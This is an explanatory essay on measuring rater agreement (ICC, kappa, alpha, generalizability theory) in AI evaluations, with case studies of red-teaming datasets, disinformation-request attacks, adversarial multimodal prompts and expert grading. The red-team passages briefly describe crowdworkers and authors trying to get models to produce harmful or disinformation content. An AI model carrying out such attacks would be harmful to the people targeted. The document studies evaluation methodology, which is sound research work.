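The ICC is a share of the total variance, so it depends on how much the responses vary. If the same raters score a set in which nearly every response is mild, so that V(response) is 0.25, their ICC drops to 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, although they make the same errors as before. This is the ICC's version of the prevalence effect. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) therefore recommends at least 30 varied items and at least three raters.

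The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has ten forms, which can give quite different values for the same data. Some measure consistency and others measure absolute agreement. Suppose rater A scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B scores the same responses 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores correlate perfectly, but A's are always one point higher. The consistency ICC leaves the variance between raters, V(rater), out of the denominator, so a constant difference between raters does not lower the value, which is 1 here. The absolute-agreement ICC includes V(rater). The variance between responses, V(response), is 1.67, V(rater) is 0.5 and there is no residual variance, so the value is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77. If a score of 4 or above counts as a failure, A reports a failure rate of 50% and B reports 25%.

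Consistency is enough for ranking models if every rater scores every model, since A's harshness then raises all the models' scores equally. Agreement is necessary for a published failure rate, or when different raters score different models. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both forms, because a consistency value well above the agreement value shows that some raters are systematically harsher. A plain correlation can't show this, but researchers often report one. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* (2014), a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation and no ICC, and that none of the studies that used an ICC specified the version.

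Evaluators must also choose between the reliability of a single rater and that of a panel's average. The formula for the average of k raters divides V(rater) and V(remainder) by k, which can change the result substantially. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of acted recordings that listeners judged, reports 0.751 for one rater and 0.99 for the average. Koo and Li's rule is to report whichever figure matches how the scores will be used. If three people rated a pilot sample but one person will rate everything else, the single-rater figure applies.

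Researchers also have to choose whether to treat the raters as a sample from a larger group or as the only raters of interest. Koo and Li allow both. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that the second option is rarely if ever appropriate. They seem right about AI evaluation, because the result has to hold for raters other than the ones hired. Scott's pi suits AI evaluation better than Cohen's kappa for the same reason.

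### How many raters to average

The formula for a panel's average goes back to 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown each published it. If one rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The reliability of an average rating follows from the shares of variance. If a single rater's reliability is 0.27, differences between responses account for 27% of the variance and everything else accounts for 73%. That reliability is low but not unusual for subjective judgements. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online discussions. Averaging three raters leaves the 27% unchanged and divides the 73% by three, so the reliability rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.243) = 0.53. With five raters it is 0.65. Reaching 0.80 takes about 11 raters, and reaching 0.90 takes 25, more than twice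 as many.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman–Brown formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark for which 13 people scored how similar the words are in each of 353 pairs. Researchers use only the average of the 13 scores, which has a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a single rater. Wong and Paritosh then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from workers on Mechanical Turk. Single ratings from the two sets agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and the 13-rater averages agreed with an alpha of 0.940. The formula's prediction, based on only two ratings per pair, closely matched the results at every panel size.

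The reliability of the combined score, called *k-rater reliability*, is the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of the whole panel. This definition also covers majority votes, for which no simple formula like Spearman–Brown exists. An evaluator can estimate this reliability by running a second panel or, if each item has enough ratings, by resampling the ratings within each item.

Wong and Paritosh want researchers to report both single-rater and k-rater reliability. The single-rater figure is especially important because, by the formula, 36 raters with an individual reliability of only 0.10 have a combined reliability of 0.80. A high k-rater figure may therefore mean that the instructions were clear, or just that the budget paid for many raters.

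The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so that one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. Human raters often break this assumption. If every rater scores a response one point too low because none of them recognises a dangerous chemical, the average of a hundred scores is still one point too low.

Worse, a shared error can look like reliability. Suppose real differences in severity make up 20% of the variance in ratings. Another 7% comes from a bias that all the raters share, such as scoring rude responses as more harmful than polite ones with the same content. The remaining 73% is each rater's own error. Because the raters share the bias, the ICC counts it as a real difference between responses and comes out at 0.27, as before. With 11 raters, the formula still gives 0.80, but real severity accounts for only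 59% of the variance in the panel's averages. Adding raters can't raise that share above 0.20/0.27, or 74%.

Evaluators can sometimes remove such a bias through study design. Stanford AIMS Lab discusses judges who favour whichever of two replies they see first. Such judges agree with one another very well, and adding more of them won't help, but swapping the order of the replies makes each biased judge contradict their earlier verdict.

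Raters may also fall into camps. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people annotating objects in images and found that agreement scores rose steeply with the first few raters and flattened beyond six to eight. When the simulated raters split into two groups of similar size that followed opposing conventions, the scores dropped even if there were more raters in total. A similar problem arises with the mental-health experts mentioned earlier, who disagreed about what AI should be doing. If half of them give a response 1 and half give it 5, the average is a stable 3, even though none of them gave it a 3.

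### More items or more raters

Evaluators usually have money for a certain number of ratings and must decide whether to spend it on more items or on more raters per item. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends the ICC so that evaluators can compare these options. The evaluator first runs a *generalizability study*, a pilot that estimates how much variance comes from each source. A *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

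When the aim is to rank models, the signal is the variance between models. Three kinds of error can reorder them: some models do unusually well or badly on particular items, some raters are unusually hard on particular models, and there is a remainder. The predicted reliability is

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × item)/items + V(model × rater)/raters + V(remainder)/(items × raters))

Suppose the pilot gives variances of 0.10 for models, 0.40 for model by item and 0.80 for the remainder. The table shows G for two possible values of the model-by-rater variance.

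| Design | Ratings per model | G if model × rater is 0.02 | G if model × rater is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 2 raters | 200 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 200 items, 2 raters | 400 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 100 items, 4 raters | 400 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Adding raters is better than adding items with the larger value, but slightly worse with the smaller one. With the larger value, two raters could never get above 0.91, however many items they scored. That value might arise if, say, some raters dislike one model's preachy tone and others don't mind it.

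A rater's general harshness doesn't appear in this formula because it affects all the models equally, but it does affect a failure rate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory for language models that rate learners' English, calls the error in comparing models relative error and the error in estimating a score itself absolute error. Absolute error also includes the variance between raters, the variance between items and their interaction, so a design good enough to rank models may be too small to support a claim that 5% of a model's responses are unsafe.

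Raters who are similarly strict aren't necessarily reliable. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters differed less than human raters in how strictly they graded essays on average. But with two writing tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.71 for the AI raters, compared with 0.81 for the humans.

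The pilot has to be *crossed*, meaning that every rater scores the same items from every model, because otherwise a harsh rater looks the same as a bad model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small crossed pilot for choosing model judges, where an extra rating takes only another model call. Human ratings cost far more, so it is more important to find out first which kind to buy. If each rater scores each response only once, the pilot also can't distinguish a rater's settled but unusual opinion from a one-time mistake. Hidden repeats, which also measure intra-rater reliability, can distinguish them.

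The limited evidence from real rating data favours collecting more ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resampled both raters and items from several datasets, including DICES. Accounting for variation between raters made differences between systems less statistically significant, and collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to regain significance. Few datasets allow this analysis because it needs many ratings per item and a record of who gave each one, and public benchmarks often omit that record.

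Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, offer a simpler method for people who already have many ratings. They draw three raters per item at random, calculate alpha, and repeat this 100 times. They then do the same with four raters, five, and so on, until alpha varies by no more than about 0.01 between draws. This shows how many raters are needed to measure agreement precisely, but not whether the agreement is good, because alpha can stabilize at 0.27 or at 0.90.

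### Where the thresholds come from

Most researchers judge whether a coefficient is high enough by looking it up on one of four scales. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published theirs in 1977 to help discuss an example in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.67, from his 1980 textbook on content analysis, have more justification. As Reidsma and Carletta explain, he had noticed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.80. Domenic Cicchetti proposed his bands in 1994 for psychological tests in clinical use. Koo and Li, citing a textbook on clinical research, suggested theirs for the ICC right after warning that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability".

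| Scale | Bands | A value of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.67 too unreliable to use; 0.67–0.80 tentative conclusions only; above 0.80 reliable | Below the floor |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent | Good |
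| Koo and Li | Below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent | Moderate |

A reliability of 0.65 is therefore acceptable by Landis and Koch's cut-offs but too low by Krippendorff's. It could also be the reliability of one fairly good rater or of the average of five raters whose individual reliability is only 0.27. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averages.

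Authors also mix up the scales. The paper on the Bangla speech recordings prints Cicchetti's bands but credits them to Koo and Li. It calls its single-rater value of 0.751 "good", which is correct on Koo and Li's scale but should be "excellent" on Cicchetti's. Inel and colleagues cite Krippendorff among their sources for treating values close to 0.6 as acceptable, although his minimum was 0.67.

Koo and Li ask readers to apply their reliability bands to the whole confidence interval, not just the estimate. In one of their examples, an ICC of 0.78 has an interval from 0.72 to 0.84, so they call the reliability "moderate to good". Under this rule, many small rating exercises would have to report something like "poor to excellent", which would be accurate.

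### Whether to have a cut-off at all

The best reason for a fixed cut-off is that evaluators can't move it after seeing their results. Ten Hove and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the label for a single dataset ranged from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient. They warn that researchers who want to defend a rating protocol could search for the coefficient that makes it look best. A fixed cut-off prevents this only if evaluators also commit to a coefficient in advance.

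Krippendorff's concern also has a statistical basis, because unreliable measurements weaken observed correlations. If two variables truly correlate at 0.50 and coders measure each with a reliability of 0.80, the expected correlation in the data is 0.40. If each reliability is only 0.50, the expected correlation is 0.25, which a small study could easily miss.

Reidsma and Carletta reply that this argument covers only random errors. People who build AI systems mostly use human labels to train and test classifiers, and there the pattern of disagreement matters more than the amount. To show this, they generated 3,000 artificial examples, each with a feature and a correct label from a set of five. They then made 200 corrupted versions of the labels to imitate human coders, with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000,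 once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

When the errors were random, the network did better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas, because random errors have no pattern to learn. But when the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so its predictions matched the coders' mistakes and its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. When the relationship between the feature and the label was very strong, accuracy was inflated this way only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it was inflated at kappas that the field considers tolerable, and with a weak one this could happen even above 0.80.

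Suppose raters tend to mark any mention of explosives as unsafe, including a question about a quarry. A safety classifier that learns this habit will score well against those raters' labels but wrongly block mining engineers. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are still related. If they are, the errors have a pattern, but finding no relationship doesn't rule out a pattern.

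Wong and colleagues object to cut-offs for a different reason. They argue that agreement depends on the task, how rare each label is and who the raters are, so no single number can suit every project. They propose repeating the rating exercise and comparing the two sets of ratings. Their main example uses 4 million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who used the same videos and the same form. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. A confidence interval calculated in any one city would not have shown this difference, because it doesn't account for variation between groups of raters.

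They also measured agreement between cities with a version of kappa that only compares raters from different groups. For "sadness", kappa was 0.51 in Mexico City, 0.52 in Budapest and 0.47 between the two, so raters agreed with those in the other city almost as well as with those in their own. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. Kuala Lumpur's agreement on contentment is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but you can't use it to predict what raters in Mexico City would call contentment.

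By contrast, kappa for "awe" was only 0.12 within both Mexico City and Budapest, and 0.08 between them. Those labels would fail any cut-off. To allow for the noise within each city, Wong and colleagues divide the between-city kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-city kappas, and get 0.69. Individual judgements of awe were very noisy, but the average judgements in the two cities were fairly similar, so a larger panel might well have produced usable scores.

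Repeating an exercise costs money, and it doesn't set a threshold either, because someone still has to decide whether 0.69 is similar enough. To avoid repeating everything, Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters re-rate a random subset, with at least two ratings per item. For a red team, that could mean sending about a hundred responses to a second team in another country or profession. The result would be a much better answer to a sceptical developer than one of the 1977 verbal labels for agreement. A cut-off is still useful as a warning. If alpha is below 0.67, the evaluator should find out why before publishing, but a subset should be re-rated even if alpha is higher.

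### What rater error does to a failure rate

None of these scales shows how wrong a published failure rate might be. That depends on the share of unsafe responses the rater catches and the share of safe responses they wrongly flag.

reported rate = (share caught × true rate) + (share wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

A rater might catch 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. If 5% of a model's responses are unsafe, this rater correctly flags 4% of all responses and wrongly flags another 2.85% (3% of the 95% that are safe), so the reported unsafe rate is about 6.9%. A second rater might also catch 80% of unsafe responses but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

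| True failure rate | Reported by first rater | Reported by second rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 17.0% |

If the first rater judges one model and the second judges another, two models with the same true failure rate of 5% will appear to fail 6.9% and 13.5% of the time, and readers would conclude that one is twice as dangerous. Even a tenfold difference can vanish. If the first rater judges a model with a true failure rate of 10% and the second judges one with a true rate of 1%, both will appear to fail 10.7% of the time.

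Percent agreement does little to reveal this. If the two raters made errors independently and both judged the first 5% model, they would agree on about 87% of its responses. Kappa would be about 0.28, which is a clearer sign of a problem but still doesn't show which rater is too strict.

If the same rater judges both models, they stay in the right order, but the rater's errors shrink the difference between them. For the first rater, true rates of 5% and 10% become 6.9% and 10.7%, so a model that fails twice as often as the other seems to fail only about one and a half times as often. Every true difference shrinks to 77% of its size, because 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77.

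An evaluator who knows both of the rater's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the first rater, (6.85 − 3)/(80 − 3) gives back the 5%, but the result is very sensitive to the share wrongly flagged. If the evaluator estimates that share at 2% when it is really 3%, the corrected rate is 6.2%, and an estimate of 4% gives 3.8%. Measuring the share to within a percentage point takes well over a thousand safe responses, and the evaluator has to rely on another rater's judgment that they are safe.

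A panel reduces the problem if its members make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of three raters like the first one catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.3% of safe ones, so the panel reports an unsafe rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 5%. But all three raters might flag the same safe responses, perhaps because the rubric has no rule for fiction about a bombing. The panel then still wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, and its members agree perfectly on them.

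## Agreement figures from red teaming and expert grading

In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 red-team attacks on its language models, about ten times as many as a similar earlier collection. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to talk an AI assistant into saying "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each conversation, the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers let the attackers decide what counted as harmful because they considered the concept too subjective to define.

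To test whether others agreed with the attackers' ratings, the researchers drew 1,000 attacks at random and had three freelancers rate each one on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

The first increase shows that much of the disagreement was about degree. Reducing the scale to success or failure removes near misses such as a 3 against a 4, which Fleiss' kappa had counted as full disagreements. But 0.49 is still low, so the raters also often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. A weighted coefficient on the original scores would have shown how much of the disagreement came from near misses, without requiring a cut-off.

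The second increase shows that attackers judge their own attacks somewhat differently from reviewers. If both groups called about the same share of attacks successful, the four-rater kappa is roughly the average over all six pairs of raters. For that average to be 0.49 when pairs of reviewers reach 0.55, pairs of one attacker and one reviewer must reach only about 0.43. The difference isn't surprising, since attackers know what they were trying to get and are grading their own work. It is small, though, and even reviewers, who had no stake in the attack, reached only 0.55.

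Rare failures can't explain the low kappas here, because attackers reported success about 35% of the time. At that rate, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict on about 80% of attacks. The missing definition of harm probably explains some of the disagreement. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that crowdworkers could judge every response, since you need to know some chemistry to tell whether drug-making instructions are dangerous. They described their results as "poor to fair agreement", a lower rating than the results would get on Landis and Koch's scale.

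### Red-team ratings since 2025

Some later figures are similar, such as the alpha of 0.50 from the red-teaming project STAR, but others are far higher or lower. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write requests for disinformation, based on false claims that fact-checkers had found circulating in the United States and India. They tested the requests on four models and used a model judge to score the outputs from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. Four of the authors then scored 200 of the outputs, with two people scoring those for each country. Fleiss' kappa was 0.962 for the US outputs and 0.650 for the Indian ones.

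Each kappa covers three raters: two authors and the model judge. In the US sample, the three can have disagreed on only about 2 of the 100 outputs. In the Indian sample, one author agreed with the judge on every output, and all of the disagreement came from the other author, who was much stricter. The judge's perfect match with the first author raises the kappa, which would be roughly 0.5 for the two authors alone. Evaluators who want to know whether people agree should leave the model judge out of the calculation, especially if they are using the same exercise to decide whether to trust the judge.

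Cuevas and colleagues note that counting a 3 as a success would raise the Indian kappa to 0.985. The strict author had evidently given a 3 to many outputs that the others gave a 4 or 5. On their scale, a 3 means the output is neutral or unobjectionable and a 4 means it probably violates the rules, so the 0.985 leaves out a disagreement about whether the outputs were objectionable, which is what the coders were supposed to judge. Each country had only two human coders, so the difference between 0.962 and 0.650 may reflect one coder's strictness and nothing about India.

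Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used many more raters in *BABELSAFE*. They built a safety benchmark in 13 language settings from AI laws and official guidelines, and had five language models label whether each item broke a given rule. They kept only items on which at least four models agreed. To check the labels, they recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed them 20 items of each of four kinds in each language setting. Ten people judged each item with the rule in front of them.

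Individual answers matched the models' label 88.1% of the time on simple requests, and 82.8% of the time both on requests disguised as professional enquiries and on those with adversarial text added. They matched 72.6% of the time on responses, which the researchers had designed to fall near the boundary of a rule. Agreement on responses varied little by language, from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese.

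None of these percentages is corrected for chance. Each one compares a person's judgment with a label that models produced, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. Two people who each match the label 72.6% of the time might agree with each other more or less often than that, depending on whether they disagree with the label on the same responses.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the majority of the ten raters matched the label on 82.7% of the 260 responses. If each rater had an independent 72.6% chance of matching on every response, the majority would match on about 89%. The shortfall suggests that many raters disagreed with the label on the same responses, rather than making scattered mistakes. On about 45 responses, the raters either tied or mostly disagreed with the models, and someone would have to decide whether the raters or the models had read the rule correctly.

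### One rating exercise, eight different alphas

Agreement can also depend on which model the raters are judging. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. Annotators rated the responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them. Seventeen annotators in the first phase and 12 in the second produced 82,256 ratings, at least 12 per response on average. They also flagged a response as a refusal if the model had simply declined to answer.

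The table gives three measures of agreement for each model. AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. The last two columns show how the ratings were spread.

| Model | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2 | Ratings of 1, including refusals | Flagged as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 | 81% | 63% |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 | 66% | 40% |
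| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 | 61% | 31% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.691 | 0.773 | 38% | 2% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.620 | 0.784 | 45% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.360 | 0.962 | 81% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.280 | 0.964 | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.276 | 0.928 | 73% | 0.4% |

The ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5 are the most reliable of the eight by AC2 but the second least reliable by alpha. Ford and colleagues attribute this to near misses, since annotators who disagreed about the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly one point apart. But alpha can also give credit for near misses. The main reason is probably that harmful responses were rare, which lowers alpha and raises AC2.

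Rarity doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Annotators gave a 1 to 81% of both GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses, yet alpha is 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals may account for much of this difference. The published exact agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 64%, is too low for a five-point scale on which 89% of ratings are a 1, because even ratings drawn at random from that distribution would match about 80% of the time. The figure would make sense if the researchers counted a refusal as a separate level below 1, as they did in their charts of disagreements. Annotators can easily recognise a refusal, so a model that often refuses gives them many easy decisions at one end of the scale. The three models with the highest alphas are also the three that refused most often. If this is right, GPT-4o's alpha of 0.936 partly reflects agreement about whether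 the model refused.

Annotators most often disagreed over whether to give a 1 or a 2 ("mildly harmful"), and this affects the main result. The attack success rates in the study's appendix closely follow the share of ratings above 1, so a one-point difference can turn a failed attack into a successful one. For Claude, that share rose from 11% to 19% between the two versions, and mild ratings account for about 70% of the increase. A panel slightly quicker to call something mildly harmful could have produced much of the rise. Ford and colleagues adjust for each annotator's strictness in a separate statistical model, but not in the plain success rates.

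### Experts grading professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a document or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and judged one better or called it a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time.

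That percentage is raw agreement and includes half credit. Each expert's judgment scores 1 for preferring the model, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the human. Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between two experts' scores, so it is 0.5 when one prefers the model and the other calls a tie.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are "less directly applicable" because their scores are ordered. This is a weak reason, since weighted kappa and the ordinal and interval versions of alpha exist for ordered scores. Their formula is the same as linear weighted kappa without the correction for chance. Under this scoring, experts who assigned their verdicts at random, in the same proportions, would agree at least 50% of the time. Scott's and Fleiss's correction for chance therefore reduces the 70.8% agreement to 0.42 at most. The result would be lower if one verdict was much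 more common than the others.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 94.4% raw agreement among evaluators. AI agents attempted 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and web games. Three trained evaluators independently judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result, taking about 11 minutes on average, and the majority decided.

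The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, so an evaluator who rejected every project without reviewing it would have matched the majority on 97.5% of that agent's projects. On average, the six agents completed 1.75% of projects acceptably. If the 94.4% agreement figure is an average over pairs of evaluators and the published pass rates are simple majority votes, Fleiss' kappa is between 0.14 and 0.36.

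The same evaluators also compared pairs of AI agents, choosing the better one or calling them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing, so their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.35. The evaluators may therefore have been no more reliable at the task with 94.4% agreement than at this one.

Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on pass or fail to decline as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Agreement should also decline as agents improve, even if evaluators are just as consistent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the top pass rate had reached 16% by mid-2026. At that rate, evaluators with the same kappa as before would agree on 77% to 83% of projects. Scale Labs, which helped to develop the index, still lists agreement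 as 94.4% on its leaderboard page.

### Doctors grading medical answers

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that OpenAI built with 262 physicians to test chatbots. In the part that measures agreement, a physician reads a model's response and marks whether it meets one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%. The paper also cites HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, which is lower, at 55% to 75%.

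These figures are probably compatible, because HealthBench measures agreement mainly with macro F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same method, explains that macro F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and about 22% of pairs disagreed. These two numbers give an F1 of about 0.86 for "met" and about 0.52 for "not met", so macro F1 is about 0.69. The 0.52 means that when one physician marks a criterion as not met, another agrees only about half the time.

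Macro F1 isn't corrected for chance, and Fleiss' kappa for the same judgments would be about 0.38. The same ratings can therefore be reported as 78% agreement, a macro F1 of 0.69 or a kappa of about 0.38.

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians. But their kappa was higher, at 0.512, because the labels "met" and "not met" were about equally common.

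For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI defines agreement as how often experts reach the same conclusion, so these figures are not corrected for chance. It describes them as "fair inter-rater reliability".

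Readers can't convert this range to kappa, because OpenAI doesn't publish the share of responses that the experts considered undesirable. If that share was half, kappa is between 0.42 and 0.54. If it was a fifth, kappa is between about 0.09 and 0.28, and agreement that low would be a serious problem for a safety evaluation. Some of the disagreement may be about values, as it was for the mental-health experts mentioned earlier.

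### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Source | Raters | What they judged | Scale | Published agreement | Corrected for chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 3 freelancers, with or without the attacker | 1,000 attacks | Five points, or success/failure | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 to 0.55 | Yes |
| Cuevas and colleagues | 2 authors and a model judge per country | 200 outputs | Five points, reduced to success/failure | Fleiss' kappa 0.962 and 0.650 | Yes |
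| Zhao and colleagues | 10 online participants per item | 1,040 requests and responses | Breaks the rule or not | 81.6% match with models' labels; 72.6% on responses | No |
| Ford and colleagues | 17 annotators, then 12 | 5,808 responses | Five points | Alpha 0.276 to 0.936 | Yes |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts in each occupation | Work on 220 tasks | Better, tie or worse | 70.8%, with half credit | No |
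| Mazeika and colleagues | 3 trained evaluators per project | Freelance projects | Pass/fail | 94.4% | No |
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually 2 physicians per case | 29,511 cases | Met/not met | 55% to 75% | No |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Over 1,800 responses | Desirable/undesirable | 71% to 77% | No |

Raw agreement was 94.4% for the freelance evaluators and 70.8% for the occupational experts, but most of this difference comes from how rarely AI agents passed. After a correction for chance, agreement is probably no higher than 0.36 for the freelance evaluators and 0.42 for the experts, so the experts could well be the more reliable group.

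Agreement figures also depend on the scale and scoring rule. On the freelance projects, evaluators who compared two AI agents agreed 56.9% of the time and chose opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In most of their other disagreements, one of them had called a tie. If these percentages refer to pairs of evaluators, the half-credit formula from *GDPval* would raise the agreement figure to about 75%, above the 70.8% for the occupational experts.

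The raters are hardly comparable. The four people who coded disinformation were co-authors who had discussed the task beforehand, while the online participants in *BABELSAFE* were strangers who were told they needed no expertise. Co-authors may agree because they share an understanding of the project that is missing from the coding guide. The kappa of 0.962 between them and their own model judge therefore doesn't show how well new raters would do with the same guide. The online participants' 72.6% is a more realistic test of written instructions, although it is also affected by any mistakes in the models' labels.

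Raters of every kind agree less on difficult items. The occupational experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. CourtGuard's raters disagreed far more on some sets of responses than on others. OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so its clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% would almost certainly have been higher on ordinary conversations. An evaluator could raise any of these figures by adding easy items, without improving agreement on the hard ones.

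Agreement figures are safer to compare within one exercise than across exercises. The three kappas from 2022 are informative because the attacks stayed the same while the researchers changed first the scale and then the set of raters. To compare two teams of raters this way, an evaluator would have to give both teams the same items and rubric.

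## Studies of why raters disagree

Raters with a kappa of 0.4 may disagree because of slips, an unclear rubric or different standards. To find out why, researchers have interviewed raters, compared people from different backgrounds and asked raters to look again at their own labels.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health, then interviewed each psychiatrist. They conclude that the raters' disagreement was principled and that better calibration could not have resolved it. Their evidence is good for one of the eight factors rated and much weaker for the others.

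### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves and varied how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. Some users only hinted at a drinking problem, for example, while others stated it outright. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists first discussed the scales and some practice ratings in a 90-minute calibration session. They then each scored every response alone, without knowing which model had written it, rating each factor from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

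| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
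| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

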